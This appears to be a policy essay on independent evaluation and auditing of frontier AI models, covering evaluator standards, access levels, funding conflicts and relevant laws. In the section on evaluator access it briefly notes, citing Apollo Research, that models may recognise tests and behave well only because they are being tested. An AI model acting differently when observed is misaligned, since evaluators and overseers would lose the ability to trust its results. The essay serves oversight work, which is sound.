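Several evaluation organisations have formed the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers at the launch from METR, SecureBio and RAND, among others. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to be able to ask the model any question and, ideally, to examine its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their findings.

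SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, has published an account of how it applies AEF-1. It asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. Developers can read the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

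It goes further than AEF-1 in some ways. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' performance on these with performance on tasks it has shared. It gives developers only summary statistics, so they can't train a model to fix its mistakes on particular tasks.

These are good rules, but SecureBio helped write the standard and also judges its own compliance. An accreditor would provide the missing outside check. Even then, two evaluators could comply with AEF-1 while using different tasks, harnesses and budgets, so their results would be credible but not necessarily comparable.

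Readers also need evaluators to disclose the circumstances they worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include six kinds of information: who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The report should also justify the choices made and state its assumptions and limitations.

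Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen reports, including all seven by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, contained nothing on selection and payment, so someone who had only the report could not have known whether the developer had paid for it. Some of this information may have been available elsewhere. The reports also came out before AEF-1, so practice may have improved since.

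### How much could the evaluator see?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make this word more precise:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suitable for |
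|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Substantial | Significant gains in ability |
| AL3 | All internal workings, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Very large gains, or releases that depend on the result |

They believe that these levels match the terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes in the Code. This is their interpretation, not the European Commission's.

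Knowing the access level would help readers most when an evaluator reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An evaluator with AL1 access may have failed to elicit the ability, while one with AL3 access can retrain the model to see whether it appears, so the same negative result is stronger evidence. Apollo Research (2026) argues that deeper access is becoming more important as models learn to recognise tests, because an evaluator who sees only the answers may not notice that a model is behaving well because it is being tested.

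The time an evaluator has also affects its results. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an evaluator has a month with a rival's model, it can fix faults in its harness and try better prompts. The rival's model may then look more dangerous only because the evaluator had time to test it properly.

Deeper access creates risks for developers. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters may learn how to defeat the safeguards, and one who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Company-managed devices, activity logs and confidentiality agreements reduce these risks. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers could undermine evaluators' independence by exerting too much control over their notes and records.

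### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to whole companies. They want auditors to examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models, because harm can arise even from a model the company never releases. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions.

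AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on what the company says and assesses risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues think that every developer of leading models should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced companies should soon aim for AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

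A higher audit level makes the findings more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the model safer or the test more similar to other companies' tests. If one company has an AAL-1 audit and another has an AAL-2 audit, a reader should have more confidence in the second auditor's findings, whether they are good or bad.

Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors". This body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw accreditation from careless firms. Each audit would list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed, for instance if the company replaced the model. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they would benefit from more demand for this work, but the problems they describe are real.

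### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, distinguishes three purposes of third-party assessment. Confirmation means checking the developer's tests, for example by running them again. Robustness means testing the same claims with the evaluator's own methods. Supplementation means giving the developer expertise it lacks, such as advice from virologists.

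Only confirmation directly checks whether a published score is correct. A company that hired virologists to help write its tests can truthfully report that outside experts took part, but readers learn much less from that than from a repeat of the tests. The Forum recommends concentrating repeat tests on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators, provided the developer doesn't decide alone which results are surprising.

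The Forum wants evaluators to receive only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues call for "deep, secure access". Developers are legitimately concerned about theft, but nobody knows in advance what an evaluator will need, and a developer that sets the minimum also limits what the evaluator can find.

The two sides are closer on comparability. The Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes third-party results hard to compare, and says the field needs common methods and accreditation. Individual companies have promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one leading developer's framework 25% for its replication commitments because the company promised to work with third parties only when it considered this warranted, and did not promise that anyone would repeat its tests.

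### Who pays the evaluator?

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer volunteers for them or commissions and pays for them. In both cases the developer controls the terms. An evaluator that depends on one large client has a reason to phrase its findings gently, even if nobody asks it to.

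Evaluators handle conflicts of interest in different ways. METR relies on donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for its assessments. It does accept free access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. SecureBio takes money from some companies to cover its costs, but it discloses this and refuses any funding that depends on the result. METR's policy removes the more obvious conflict of interest, but both organisations still need developers to invite them back to test models before release.

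Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending would be about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion a year and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. Evaluators assigned to a company would rotate after a set period.

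A common fund could also make results more comparable, because it could pay one evaluator to run the same tests on several companies' models. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum help start the fund. Because the Forum's members are the companies being evaluated, it is essential that an independent nonprofit administer the money, as Koivula and Tlaie also propose.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to that of employees. This could solve many of the problems with access and time. However, Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over publishing the findings, which are of little use to outside parties if evaluators can't publish them.

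### What the laws require

A law can require developers to disclose their results, to have someone independent check them, or to use common test methods. These duties solve different problems, and the main legal and voluntary instruments cover them unevenly:

| Instrument | Disclosure | Independent checking | Common test methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, mostly to the EU's AI Office | Yes, with exceptions | No |
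| California's SB 53 | Yes, to the public | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, to the public | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, to the public | Yes, annual audits from 2028 | No |
| White House Accord | Not among the deadlines announced in December | Yes, outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | No |

The EU Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report their evaluations of the most capable models to the AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. How easily a company can use the second exception depends on what "qualified" means. In June 2026 the European Commission was still seeking experts' advice on the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have (*Call for participants*,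 2026).

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They also have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were. The RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law ensures that two companies' published results come from similar tests.

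Illinois goes further by requiring qualified, independent professionals to audit large developers every year. These audits should make it harder for a company to misreport its results or ignore its own policy. But if auditors check each company against its own framework, two companies can both pass after using different tests and thresholds, much as US states use different standards to rate their pupils "proficient".

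The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will therefore start before these standards exist, and standards for internal controls differ from standards for testing models.

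Other laws deal with the evaluators themselves. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, comes closest to an accreditation scheme. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a state agency will recognise "independent verification organizations" that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut has started a pilot that lets the state select up to five such organisations to test AI systems against standards the state sets. If the organisations all apply the same standards in the same way, the pilot could produce more comparable results than the larger schemes.

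The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require licensed organisations to assess large developers every six months. It has not become law.

### Would common standards come too early?

SWE-bench Verified shows why legislators might hesitate to prescribe a test. In 2025 it would have been an obvious choice for a law requiring a coding test, because nearly every leading company reported it. A legal duty to report the score would have kept the benchmark in use after OpenAI's audit discredited it in February 2026, and given companies a reason to keep training for it.

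Because methods for testing AI are changing so quickly, NIST outlined a general standard that would give organisations a framework for designing their own tests instead of detailed instructions. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. General standards like NIST's are less likely to become obsolete, but they do little to make results comparable.

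Standards may also favour large firms. A $10 million assessment is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing but could ruin a small one. The RAISE Act avoids much of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is harder to limit the largest companies' influence over the rules, because they can afford to send staff to every standards committee and may persuade the committees to adopt methods they already use.

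Small evaluators face similar obstacles. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that none of the eight with an African evaluator documented all the conditions in AEF-1. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. If regulators accepted only evaluators who met every condition, they would exclude some good ones for lacking access that only developers can grant. A fair accreditation scheme would have to give evaluators a right to that access, or at least judge their competence separately from the access they received on a particular occasion.

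These objections are strong arguments against writing a particular benchmark into law, but much weaker ones against accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025 requires each laboratory to show that its methods work but doesn't prescribe one method for all of them, so the methods can improve without a new law. Proficiency tests are even less likely to preserve bad methods, because the coordinator can use a new model and new items in every round. They would also let a small evaluator show that it gets the same results as a large one.
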